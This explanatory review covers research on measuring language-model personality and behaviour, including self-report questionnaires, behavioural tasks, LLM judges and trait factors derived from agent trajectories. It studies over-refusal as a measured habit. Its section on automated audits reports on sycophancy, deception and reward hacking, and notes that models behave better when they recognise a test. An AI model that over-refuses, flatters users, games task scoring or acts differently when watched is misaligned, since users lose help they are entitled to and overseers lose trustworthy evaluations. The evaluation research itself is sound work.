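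The prepared replies are also realistic enough that the models might have written something similar. For each query, the researchers had the model write ten replies, then ranked these and the five prepared replies by probability. The most probable prepared reply typically came fourth. Even so, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a prepared reply is an indirect measure of what a model would write freely.

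They also tested why questionnaire answers are so consistent. "Has a forgiving nature" obviously measures agreeableness, but it is less obvious what a reply about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing measures. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, models scored .83 on F1, an accuracy index, for the 44-item BFI and .09 for the replies. This fits Han and colleagues' finding of strong contamination for both the BFI and the 40-item values questionnaire. A model that recognises which trait an item measures can answer consistently without having any stable tendency.

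To test this explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the traits less obvious, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on which trait the item was about. This share fell from 49% to 24% for the BFI, with a drop in all eight models. It fell from 53% to 43% for the values questionnaire, with a drop in only five models. On average, scores on the rewritten items also agreed better with the replies.

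This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models look more consistent, at least on the BFI. But the new items are also more specific. For example, someone can be talkative without outlasting everybody else in a conversation. People might also answer the new items less consistently, and giving both versions to a human sample would show how much of the drop in consistency is specific to models.

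Instruction tuning may strengthen the effect. Across four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the share for the original values items from 42% to 61%, but left it at about 45% for the rewritten ones. The effect of tuning was larger for the original items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few for statistical significance. The BFI showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

### A questionnaire about model habits

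Contreras kept the agreement scale but changed the traits to habits that earlier research had found to differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily, apologising and adding disclaimers. Contreras grouped these into 12 topics and wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios for each, making 300 items. One statement reads "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse". Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

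Contreras then ran a factor analysis of the 240 statements, the technique that produced the Big Five. It groups items whose answers rise and fall together across models into factors, and researchers name each factor after the items with the highest loadings (those most strongly linked to it). The analysis kept 100 statements, which formed five factors:

| Factor | What a high score is meant to show | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
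|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 29 | .972 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | 26 | .974 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 16 | .936 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | .930 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 19 | .940 |

The factors came from the first 15 runs and reappeared almost unchanged in the other 15. They also stayed mostly the same when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, although verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. None of the factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for multiple tests, but with 25 models only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

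The number of factors was partly a matter of judgement. The rule Contreras preregistered (published before collecting the data) suggested 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors. Even a flexible version of the five-factor model scored .65 on a fit index where 1 is perfect, well below the preregistered threshold of .90.

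### Comparing self-reports with 2,500 replies

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user messages, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model. In one message testing deference, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. In one testing verbosity, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell.

The 151 human raters judged 300 of the 2,500 replies. For each reply, they rated one statement per factor, such as one about whether the AI had held back from fully engaging with the request. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the same statements, but none rated models from its own company. Software also counted words, disclaimers and other features of the text.

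Contreras averaged the scores for each model and correlated them across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The reliability of the human ratings ranged from .31 to .62, so the highest correlation the study could have found was between .55 and .78, depending on the factor. The average is far below that. People and LLM judges also agreed fairly well about the same models, so the replies contain differences that a good questionnaire could have predicted.

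An average correlation of .09 is also within the range found between questionnaires and laboratory tasks in people, so it isn't evidence that models know themselves less well than people do. But it was reasonable to expect a higher correlation here, because these statements describe specific habits in conversation and the behaviour came from conversations.

Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, or .71 after correction for unreliability, but its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. A second analysis gives the result some support, since self-reported verbosity correlated positively with human ratings within 13 of the 20 prompts. The models seem to report how much they add without being asked, rather than how long their replies are. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with word count, compared with .35 with offers of further help.

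For guardedness, the correlation was −.14 across all 20 prompts but .35 on the four meant to test that trait, such as a request for a thriller scene about getting a fake driving licence. Other prompts, such as a question about the fall of Rome, give a model little reason to be cautious. The .35 rests on only six to nine ratings per model and isn't significant after correction, so it doesn't show that the self-reports work. But it does mean the −.14 is only weak evidence that they fail. Restricting every factor to its own four prompts didn't help overall, giving an average correlation of .01.

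The scenarios and statements cover the same 12 topics, so the study could also test the effect of format. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −.067. If both measured the same habits, a model that agreed with statements about apologising would also tend to pick the apologetic option in a scenario. Scenario scores are probably noisy because they come from only five items per topic, but noise would usually weaken a real relationship rather than remove it. Contreras used only the statements to predict behaviour, so the scenarios might have predicted it better or worse.

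### What the five scales measure

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of self-report in language models, since it can no longer be explained by human traits that don't suit them. This conclusion depends on the new scales measuring what their names suggest, and the published scoring key gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Agreeing with any item raises the score on the guardedness, boldness and verbosity scales, and lowers it on the responsiveness and deference scales. The responsiveness scale includes both "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". These statements are close to opposites, but a model that disagrees with both gets a high score on both, so the scale could partly measure a general tendency to disagree.

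The correlations between the scales are partly consistent with acquiescence. A tendency to disagree would raise responsiveness and deference and lower the other three. The three largest correlations all have the expected sign: .43 between responsiveness and deference, −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −.64 between deference and guardedness. The other seven are weak, so acquiescence can't explain all the differences between models. Contreras recognises that it may have raised the alphas, but reports a difference of at most 0.22 points between items written in opposite directions. However, a model that answered 4 to everything would show no difference after scoring.

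Some items also correspond poorly to what the human raters judged. Raters assessed whether the AI deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement, while the deference scale gives points for disagreeing with statements about using encouraging language. A model can be unenthusiastic without being deferential. The models' deference scores also had little variation to correlate with the ratings, since they all fell between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale.

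An earlier version of the study averaged items that ran in opposite directions without reverse-scoring one set. Its guardedness scores correlated at −.42 with the correct ones, and it reported a positive link with human ratings that disappeared after the correction. Contreras, who worked alone, disclosed the error and released the data and code, so other researchers can remove each model's general tendency to agree and test whether the remaining scores predict behaviour any better.

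### When models agree with each other

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. A researcher using only LLM judges would probably have concluded that the scale worked well.

Contreras suggests that the judges and the models answering the questionnaire may have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model could describe itself in those terms, and a judge could reward replies that fit them, even if people found the replies no more responsive. Using three judges and checking that they agree doesn't solve this if all three have the same bias. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings, which rose to .67 after Contreras controlled for them.

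If one common factor produces the scores from self-reports, judges and people, with non-negative loadings *a*, *b* and *c* respectively, then self-reports correlate with judges at *ab*, judges with people at *bc*, and self-reports with people at *ac*. The product of the first two correlations is *ab*²*c*, which can't exceed *ac* because *b* is at most 1. Self-reports and people should therefore correlate at .53 × .59 or more, about .31 (the paper gives .32). The observed correlation of .18 is lower, but the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single factor remains possible.

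The difference between .53 and .18 was significant in a direct test (p = .042), but would not be after correction for testing all five factors. Noise may explain part of the difference. The judges rated all 2,500 replies, while the human scores for responsiveness had a reliability of only .47. If people and judges were measuring the same thing, and the judges measured it perfectly, the low reliability of the human scores would by itself reduce a correlation of .53 to about .36, which is within the confidence interval around .18 (−.21 to .46).

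More ratings per model would reduce this noise, but the study would also need more models and a wider range of prompts to show that LLM judges share a bias with self-reports. Until then, agreement between a model's self-report and another model's rating is weak evidence that either matches what people observe in the model. Contreras recommends checking LLM judges against human ratings before using them to validate a questionnaire.

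## Scoring behaviour with matched tasks, human raters and model judges

Behavioural scores need as much validation as questionnaires, because either could be wrong when the two disagree. For example, a score from the card game may partly reflect a model's skill at arithmetic.

### From a definition to a score

A researcher who wants to measure how much risk a model takes first needs to define risk-taking, for example as choosing an option that could cause a serious loss when a safer one is available. This definition leaves out breaking rules and giving blunt medical advice, which other people might also call risky. A model might often do one of these things and rarely do another, so two researchers with different definitions could rank the same models differently.

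The researcher then invents a situation, such as a user with £10,000 in savings who asks how much of it to put into one company's shares. The model's reply will depend on what it knows about investing and how its developer trained it to handle financial questions, as well as on any general taste for risk. If every model suggests £500, the researcher can't use the situation to distinguish between them.

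The researcher then records the amount each model suggests. Some models will give a range, ask about the user's debts or decline to name a figure. Leaving those replies out may remove the most cautious models from the sample, while counting them as £0 treats declining to name a figure as advice not to invest.

Finally, the researcher turns the replies into scores. If only the amount counts, a model that suggests £2,000 scores as riskier than one that suggests £1,000. An LLM judge that reads the whole reply could rate the £2,000 suggestion as less risky if it comes with four paragraphs of warnings. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but the researcher can check them by asking people to read the replies, and by testing whether the models that score as riskier also take more risks in other tasks, such as deleting files that they can't restore.

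### Matching tasks to facets

For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose situations by first testing them on people. They used the BFI-2, which divides each Big Five trait into three narrower facets. Openness, for example, consists of intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity and creative imagination. They adapted experiments from psychology and behavioural economics into short tasks, each meant to reveal one facet, and ended up with 11.

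In the task for aesthetic sensitivity, the participant is buying a plain but functional metal cup for 99 points. They say how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for an artistic upgrade that doesn't make the cup more useful. A second prompt asks for an explanation of about 50 words. GPT-5.4 reads both answers, along with a definition of the facet and the related questionnaire items, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

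The explanation makes this score partly a self-report. A model that offers 20 points and writes about its love of poetry might score higher than one that offers 40 and doesn't mention art.

Participants in China completed the tasks and the BFI-2. When scores on a task didn't correlate significantly with the matching questionnaire facet, the researchers revised the task and tested it again, over three rounds. The final samples were 94 people for nine of the tasks and 47 for the other two. The correlations ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness, which is high for laboratory tasks.

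This procedure probably makes the correlations look stronger than they are. To be significant, a correlation has to exceed about .20 with 94 people and about .29 with 47, so no weaker result could pass. The procedure also kept tasks that passed by luck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the final tasks on new participants.

The procedure also validates the behavioural tasks against self-reports, then uses those tasks to check the accuracy of self-reports. This is reasonable if people describe themselves fairly accurately, but a task that revealed a tendency people don't notice in themselves would have failed this validation.

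### Quantile mapping

An LLM judge may give nearly everyone a 4, while people's questionnaire scores are spread more widely. To put the two on a common scale, Yang and colleagues use quantile mapping, which replaces each judge score with the questionnaire scores found at the same position in the ranking. Here is an invented example with five scores of each kind, sorted from lowest to highest:

| | Lowest | | | | Highest |
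|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| People's questionnaire scores | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The five judge scores are one 3, three 4s and one 5, so the 4s cover the ranking from 20% to 80%. The questionnaire scores in that range are 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, which average 3.0, so every 4 becomes a 3.0. By the same method, the 3 becomes 1.5 and the 5 becomes 4.5.

The result depends on whose responses the judge ranked, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If they had used only the models' responses, the average model would automatically score close to the average person. The published scores suggest they didn't, since the models average 3.18 for neuroticism on the tasks and people average 2.89.

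If the ranking does come from people, the mapping gives them nearly the same average on the tasks as on the questionnaire, however they behave. Their self-reported neuroticism is only 0.08 points lower than their behavioural score, but the mapping would hide the difference even if everyone understated their neuroticism, so the small gap isn't evidence that people describe it accurately.

### The knowledge-decision gap

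Yang and colleagues compare a model's self-report with its behaviour using what they call the knowledge-decision gap:

gap = average over the five traits of (self-report score − behavioural score)²

GPT-4o's differences on the five traits are 0.47, 0.23, 0.67, −0.78 and −0.17. Their squares average 0.27, but the published gap is 0.283 because the researchers calculate the gap separately for each of three runs, then average the results.

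They tested 14 models at a temperature of zero, with the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. These are some of the results, with the self-report score before the behavioural score:

| | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.59, 3.50 | 2.82, 2.89 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00, 2.96 | 3.00, 2.49 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72, 3.49 | 2.55, 3.33 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.08, 3.79 | 2.22, 2.93 | 0.505 |
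| GLM-5 | 4.89, 3.95 | 1.08, 3.39 | 1.789 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.53, 3.54 | 1.89, 3.56 | 1.834 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4.58, 2.51 | 1.36, 2.95 | 2.170 |

Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap than people. All but Qwen3 1.7B scored lower on neuroticism in self-reports than in the tasks, which fits the social desirability bias that Salecha and colleagues found. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap grew with model size, from 0.189 for the smallest model to 1.541 for the largest. Yang and colleagues caution that these models also differ in how they were trained and how they reason.

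A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model's self-reports are accurate. Qwen3 1.7B has the smallest gap because most of its scores on both measures are near the middle of the scale, as the researchers point out.

The gap also doesn't show whether the questionnaire can rank models. Correlating the published scores across the 14 models gives −.17 for extraversion, −.10 for agreeableness, .45 for conscientiousness, −.42 for neuroticism and .07 for openness. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about .53 to be significant, so these figures don't rule out a modest relationship, but they provide no evidence that self-reports generally rank models correctly.

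When the self-report and the task were in the same conversation, the average gap between them across seven models fell from 0.890 to 0.419, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.834 to 0.350. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar effect for conformity, and Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier answers may prime later ones.

Two further experiments tried to change the models' behaviour. When the researchers told the models to be high or low in a trait, self-reports came closer to the requested level than behaviour did in 12 of the 14 models, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then had models state their personality, say which traits the situation involved and plan a consistent response before acting. This reduced the average gap between self-report and behaviour across 13 models from 1.130 to 0.892. In seven models where the two methods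 were compared, a simple reminder of the persona achieved most of the same improvement. These prompts make a model act more like its self-description, but they don't make the questionnaire better at predicting what the model does without them.

### Whether human pairings hold in models

Even a strong correlation in people wouldn't guarantee that a task works for models. Someone who spends 60 points on a more attractive cup has fewer points left and sees the cup every day, whereas a model loses nothing by naming a high number and never uses the cup. Its answer may reflect how people usually write about design, or what it has learned about sensible spending. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the pairings carry over from people to models.

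Researchers could test this assumption by giving models several tasks for each facet. If the models that pay most for the decorated cup also favour appearance over function when they design a website or choose a gift, the price they pay probably reflects a broader tendency. ActTraitBench has only one task per facet, so it can't show whether the behaviour recurs across situations.

### Ratings by users

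Someone who has talked to a model can judge things that a single number leaves out, such as whether it responded to signs that the user was upset or apologised without correcting its mistake. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared users' impressions of chatbots with the chatbots' questionnaire answers. The figures here are from the original preprint, which was revised in 2025.

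The researchers created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each had a prompt that set one Big Five trait to an extreme, with descriptions such as "extremely kind", and gave it one of five jobs. Each of 500 participants completed a task with one chatbot, then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire. The chatbots answered the same questionnaire and two longer ones about themselves. Self-reports and users' ratings correlated as follows:

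| Trait | All chatbots | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .20 | .19 | .40 | .03 | .28 | .05 |
| Agreeableness | .58 | .54 | .58 | .58 | .60 | .56 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | .28 | .44 | −.03 | .39 | .03 |
| Neuroticism | .33 | .31 | .30 | .13 | .49 | .34 |
| Openness | .23 | .19 | .23 | .15 | .33 | .14 |

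The chatbots' scores on the three questionnaires correlated at .81 or higher for every trait, so inconsistent self-reports aren't a good explanation for the low figures. Noise in the users' ratings may explain them, because only one person rated each chatbot. If a single rating had a reliability of .40, for example, even a perfect questionnaire would correlate with it at only about .63.

The chatbot's task also limits which traits users can observe. In travel planning, users rated chatbots prompted to be high in conscientiousness at 4.60 on that trait on average, compared with 3.20 for those prompted to be low in it. In social support, the averages were 3.93 and 3.97. Planning a trip gives a careless chatbot chances to make visible mistakes, such as forgetting the return flight, while offering sympathy requires little organisation. A rating therefore describes a chatbot in the conversations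 the rater saw, and might be different for another task.

Users' ratings of personality correlated much more strongly with how much they liked the interaction than self-reported traits did. In travel planning, perceived conscientiousness correlated at .76 with the quality of the experience, while no self-reported trait correlated beyond ±.17 in any task. But the same person rated both the personality and the experience, so someone who enjoyed the conversation may have given higher marks for both.

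In Science News' *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?*, researcher Ziang Xiao says that "people's perceptions should be the ground truth". This makes sense for a trait such as warmth, because much of what a developer wants to know is how warm the model seems to people. It works less well for honesty, because a model that lies convincingly will seem honest to its users.

### Ratings by several observer agents

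Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, used language models as observers, which makes it easy to collect many ratings of the same agent. They gave 100 GPT-4o agents a name, an age and a personality, with each Big Five trait set to one of six levels. Each of these agents was then rated by 15 other GPT-4o agents playing its friends, relatives and colleagues. Each observer had five conversations with the agent before rating it on a 50-item questionnaire, and the researchers averaged the 15 ratings.

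They also asked people to rate agents from the conversations, though only on a small scale. The correlations for four of the traits were:

| | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and self-report | .97 | .95 | .94 | .93 |
| Assigned level and observers | .55 | .84 | .84 | .86 |
| Human ratings and self-report | −.25 | .79 | .63 | .22 |
| Human ratings and observers | .48 | .76 | .85 | .42 |

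The self-reports matched the prompts almost perfectly but matched human ratings much less consistently. Huang and Hadfi conclude that the self-reports reflect the instructions rather than the behaviour. The observers' ratings were closer to the human ratings on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while the self-reports were slightly closer on extraversion and conscientiousness.

Adding observers helped up to about five to seven, but made little difference after that. The researchers compare this to the roughly five people in someone's closest social circle. A simpler explanation is that each added rating improves an average less than the one before. If two observers' ratings correlate at .50, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .83 for five observers, .88 for seven and .94 for fifteen.

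Averaging only removes errors that differ between observers. All the observers here were the same model as the agent they rated, so adding more observers would not remove a bias they shared. They rated the agents 0.91 points more agreeable than the agents rated themselves, a difference of more than one standard deviation. In people, the difference between self-ratings and ratings by others is less than 0.27 standard deviations for every Big Five trait. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training to please users caused this gap. An agent with an unkind persona may rate itself as unkind but behave politely, or the observers may rate too generously.

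Ratings also varied with the observer's relationship to the agent. Colleagues gave higher ratings for conscientiousness than friends or relatives did, and relatives gave higher ratings for agreeableness than colleagues did. The agents may have behaved differently at work and at home, as people do. But the observers also took part in the conversations, so their own roles could have affected both the agent's behaviour and the ratings. Having the same observers rate transcripts of other observers' conversations would help separate these explanations.

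### Fixed choices and free answers

Researchers can avoid using a judge by having a model choose from a fixed set of actions, each scored in advance. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this format with free answers. A user simulator is a language model that plays a particular user, for example to test a chatbot without recruiting people.

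The simulated users included 75 fictional characters and public figures from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on personalities. Another 200 came from single conversations in two collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS. Four models played all of them and completed three tests of the same six BFI-2 facets:

- 18 questionnaire items, answered five times in different orders
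- 30 scenarios with fixed options, each worth 1 to 5 points
- 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored three times from 1 to 5

For each facet, the researchers correlated the scores across personas. The averages were:

| Source of the personas | Self-report and scenario choices | Self-report and free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personality Database | .80 | .71 |
| WildChat | .79 | .67 |
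| LMSYS | .69 | .59 |

Scenario choices had the higher correlation for every facet in all three groups. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the judge's scores. But choosing a fixed option is also more like filling in a questionnaire, so the similar format could explain the higher correlation.

Votes on the Personality Database, an outside comparison, correlated at .57 with scenario choices and .52 with free answers. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. The votes correlated best with the self-reports (.62).

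These correlations are far higher than most of those for models without personas, probably because the same persona description affects all three tests, as it did in the writing task that Serapio-García and colleagues set. To answer the open questions, a model also has to invent an account of what the persona did, rather than act. The results therefore show only that models can portray a character consistently in several formats.

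A consistent portrayal can also be inaccurate. When the prompt contained only raw dialogue from a character or public figure, models' answers agreed with their self-reports at .65 to .78, depending on the model, but agreed with the public's votes at only .47 to .55.

### Biases of LLM judges

Some errors by LLM judges affect only the level or spread of the scores, while others change which model ranks higher. Yang and colleagues describe judges that cluster their scores in the middle or at the extremes, and cite research in which judges avoided assigning negative traits such as neuroticism. A judge that subtracts half a point from every model's neuroticism score leaves the ranking unchanged. Quantile mapping can correct such an error because it changes the scores without reversing their order.

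The mapping can't correct a judge that favours long answers. If one model is more cautious but another writes twice as much about caution, the judge may wrongly rank the second model higher, and the mapping will preserve that order. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore length and vivid writing, support its score with quotations and look for evidence against a high score. These instructions are sensible, but a judge may not follow them.

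Comparing model judges with human raters is a better check. Yang and colleagues had four people score 200 responses to five of their tasks, half written by people and half by models. GPT-5.4 matched the median human score exactly 64% of the time and was within one point 98.5% of the time. This is good evidence that it applied the scoring rules much as people would, but not that the rules measure the right trait, because the human raters used the same rules.

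Agreement between judges is less informative. Zhang and colleagues rescored free answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the resulting correlations differed by only .019 on average. But all three judges could share a preference, and Contreras found that self-reported responsiveness was more closely related to LLM judges' ratings than to human ratings. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score GPT-4o, which may also be a problem because both models come from the same company.

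### Automated audits

Developers also score behaviour with automated audits, which don't need a questionnaire. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source audit tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri tests for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. In the first published tests, Anthropic ran 111 starting instructions on 14 models.

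An instruction might be to test whether a model praises a weak business plan. A model called the auditor then plays the user, describes the plan and perhaps says it has already quit its job. Anthropic explains that the auditor can also invent tools, simulate their results, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then reads each transcript and scores it for the behaviours of interest.

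Testing a model in conversation with an auditor covers many more situations than a single card game, and the model acts instead of describing itself. But the auditor adapts to each reply, so two models may end up in quite different conversations. A model with a higher sycophancy score may be more sycophantic, or the auditor may have pressed it harder. Repeating each instruction many times would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not correct for an auditor that consistently treats some models differently.

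Petri 3.0 includes Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Anthropic's announcement of these changes includes no comparison of the judge's scores with human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would find the same models sycophantic.

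Anthropic has paid more attention to whether models recognise that they are being tested. A model that recognises an audit may behave better than usual, much as models give more flattering answers when they recognise a personality questionnaire. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to counter this, and an add-on to version 3.0 can run tests with the system prompt and software that a model uses in deployment.

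Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026) tested this approach in audits for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly. They gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The artificial setting may therefore have had little effect on this behaviour, although most of the improved transcripts were still distinguishable from real use.

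## Deriving traits from what agents do in tasks

To build ActTraitBench or run an audit with Petri, researchers first choose a trait or tendency, then create situations that should reveal it. They can also name the traits last, after collecting records of many models doing ordinary tasks, describing the behaviour, and keeping the features that recur and distinguish one model from another. Psychologists found the Big Five in much the same way, but started from words instead of behaviour.

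Suppose 20 models each fix 50 software bugs, and a researcher measures hundreds of features of their behaviour, including how often each model tests its repair before submitting it. This ranges from 20% of runs for one model to 90% for another. If the models rank in a similar order for checking their work when they analyse data or book flights, this habit fits the definition of a trait. The researcher does not have to decide in advance whether it belongs to conscientiousness.

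### Collecting and describing the runs

Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Their method, A-B-D (for "Agent Behavioral-Data"), was published in September 2026. It starts from 345,667 trajectories, which are the full records of agents' runs, including messages, tool calls and results. The trajectories came from 21 public benchmarks covering programming, research, office work and other tasks.

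The researchers discarded about 132,000 runs, mostly because the model was outside their target group, the run was too short, or only its result was available. They dropped another 34,000, nearly all from models that appeared in only one kind of task. Finally, they kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, kind of task and harness (the software that runs the agent). That left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

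The cap of 30 limits the influence of the largest collections, but 51% of the runs still come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Zhao and colleagues say that no single source dominates the sample, but they list Terminal-Bench 2.0 as two sources. Together, the two contribute to six of the 12 kinds of task, so some behaviour that recurs across tasks classed as different recurs in much the same environment.

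The researchers then described each run with 318 features. For 211 of these, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read all 947,383 steps and labelled short quotations with one of ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning or executing. These 211 features record how common each action is, which actions occur together or follow one another, and when in the run they occur. The other 107 features describe language. After removing code and file names, the researchers used the program LIWC-22 to count words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and negation.

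The ten kinds of action come from a scheme in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which was built from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. Two people who independently labelled 20 new descriptions agreed well, with a kappa of .87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But researchers' descriptions of agents are much tidier than the agents' own output. When Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with a person's on 56 real steps, kappa was only .30 overall, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. The model marked planning in 22 steps and the person marked it in 11.

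Averaging over thousands of runs doesn't remove systematic labelling mistakes. If GPT-OSS-120B labels "Let me now look at the file" as a plan, a model that often writes this sentence will appear to plan a lot in every task. Its score would be stable and would distinguish it from other models, even though the score reflected the model's phrasing rather than how much it plans.

### Removing the effects of the task and the harness

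The harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes the results back, can change the model's behaviour considerably. Gao and colleagues labelled 100 runs each from HyperAgent and SWE-agent, two systems for fixing problems in software projects. Executing made up 17.3% of the labelled behaviour in HyperAgent and 29.5% in SWE-agent. The sampled problems may account for some of the difference, but anyone comparing models across the two systems could easily mistake an effect of the harness for a trait of the model.

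Zhao and colleagues estimated these effects separately for each feature:

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

They then subtracted the task and harness effects. This works if a harness affects every model equally. Suppose a harness tells agents to plan before each action, which raises model A's share of planning by 30 percentage points and doesn't affect model B. With equal numbers of runs, the estimated harness effect is about 15 points. After the subtraction, A appears to plan 15 points more in that harness than elsewhere, and B appears to plan 15 points less. The adjustment can't distinguish a general inclination to plan from a readiness to follow instructions about planning.

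### Filtering the features

The researchers next put the features through three filters:

| Filter | Question | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Do two halves of a model's runs on one kind of task have similar averages? | .70 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Do the models differ in similar ways on different kinds of task? | .30 | 118 |
| Share of variance due to the model | How much of the variation lies between models? | .10 | 79 |

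The first figure is a split-half reliability with the usual Spearman-Brown correction. The second is an average correlation between kinds of task, and Zhao and colleagues chose .30 because consistency across situations rarely exceeds this in people. The third is:

share due to the model = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs of the same model)

A share of .10 means that 90% of the remaining variation is between runs of the same model, so a single run reveals little about the model. Averaging over more runs helps a great deal, as averaging over occasions did for Epstein. If the runs are independent, the average of 30 has a reliability of 30 × .10 / (1 + 29 × .10), or .77.

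Zhao and colleagues conclude that agent behaviour has a stable structure, but this is partly a result of how they filtered the features. They removed 239 of the 318 features, so the conclusion applies only to the quarter that passed tests of stability. Filtering also favours features that, by chance, looked more stable than they are. But chance can't explain most of the result, because many features passed easily. The share of planning, for example, scored .96, .52 and .24 on the three tests.

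The researchers also repeated the entire procedure 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. On average, 87% of the action features and 94% of the language features selected in either the original analysis or a repeat were selected in both, so no single kind of task is responsible for the whole result. But each repeat still used 11 of the 12 kinds, and none tested whether the selected features could predict how models differ on the kind left out. A stricter test would be to choose features using some tasks and measure their stability only on others.

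### Six factors and their names

Factor analysis, the method Contreras used on questionnaire items, grouped the 79 features into six factors. The first two in this table come from actions and the others from language:

| Factor | What a high score means | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
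| Talkative | Writes full sentences rather than terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Writes phrases such as "let me check" and "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

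The first two factors explain 78% of the variation between models in the 31 remaining features of action. This figure is high partly because the features overlap, with ten counting planning in different ways and nine counting reasoning. A model that plans at nearly every step will also plan early, late and after executing something, so the planning features almost have to rise together.

Several factor names imply more than the factors measure. A model that writes "please" and "we" while deleting the wrong files would still score high on "responsible". The "talkative" factor measures the form of sentences and doesn't depend on how much a model writes, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Less loaded names, such as "collaborative wording" and "full sentences", would make these factors harder to misread.

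"Planful" is closer to what the word ordinarily means, but it only covers plans that appear in the record. Some developers release little or none of a model's private reasoning, so any plans in the hidden part go uncounted. This could be one reason why 15 of the 18 OpenAI models scored below average. It can't be the only one, because OpenAI's two open-weight models also scored low, and users can read their reasoning.

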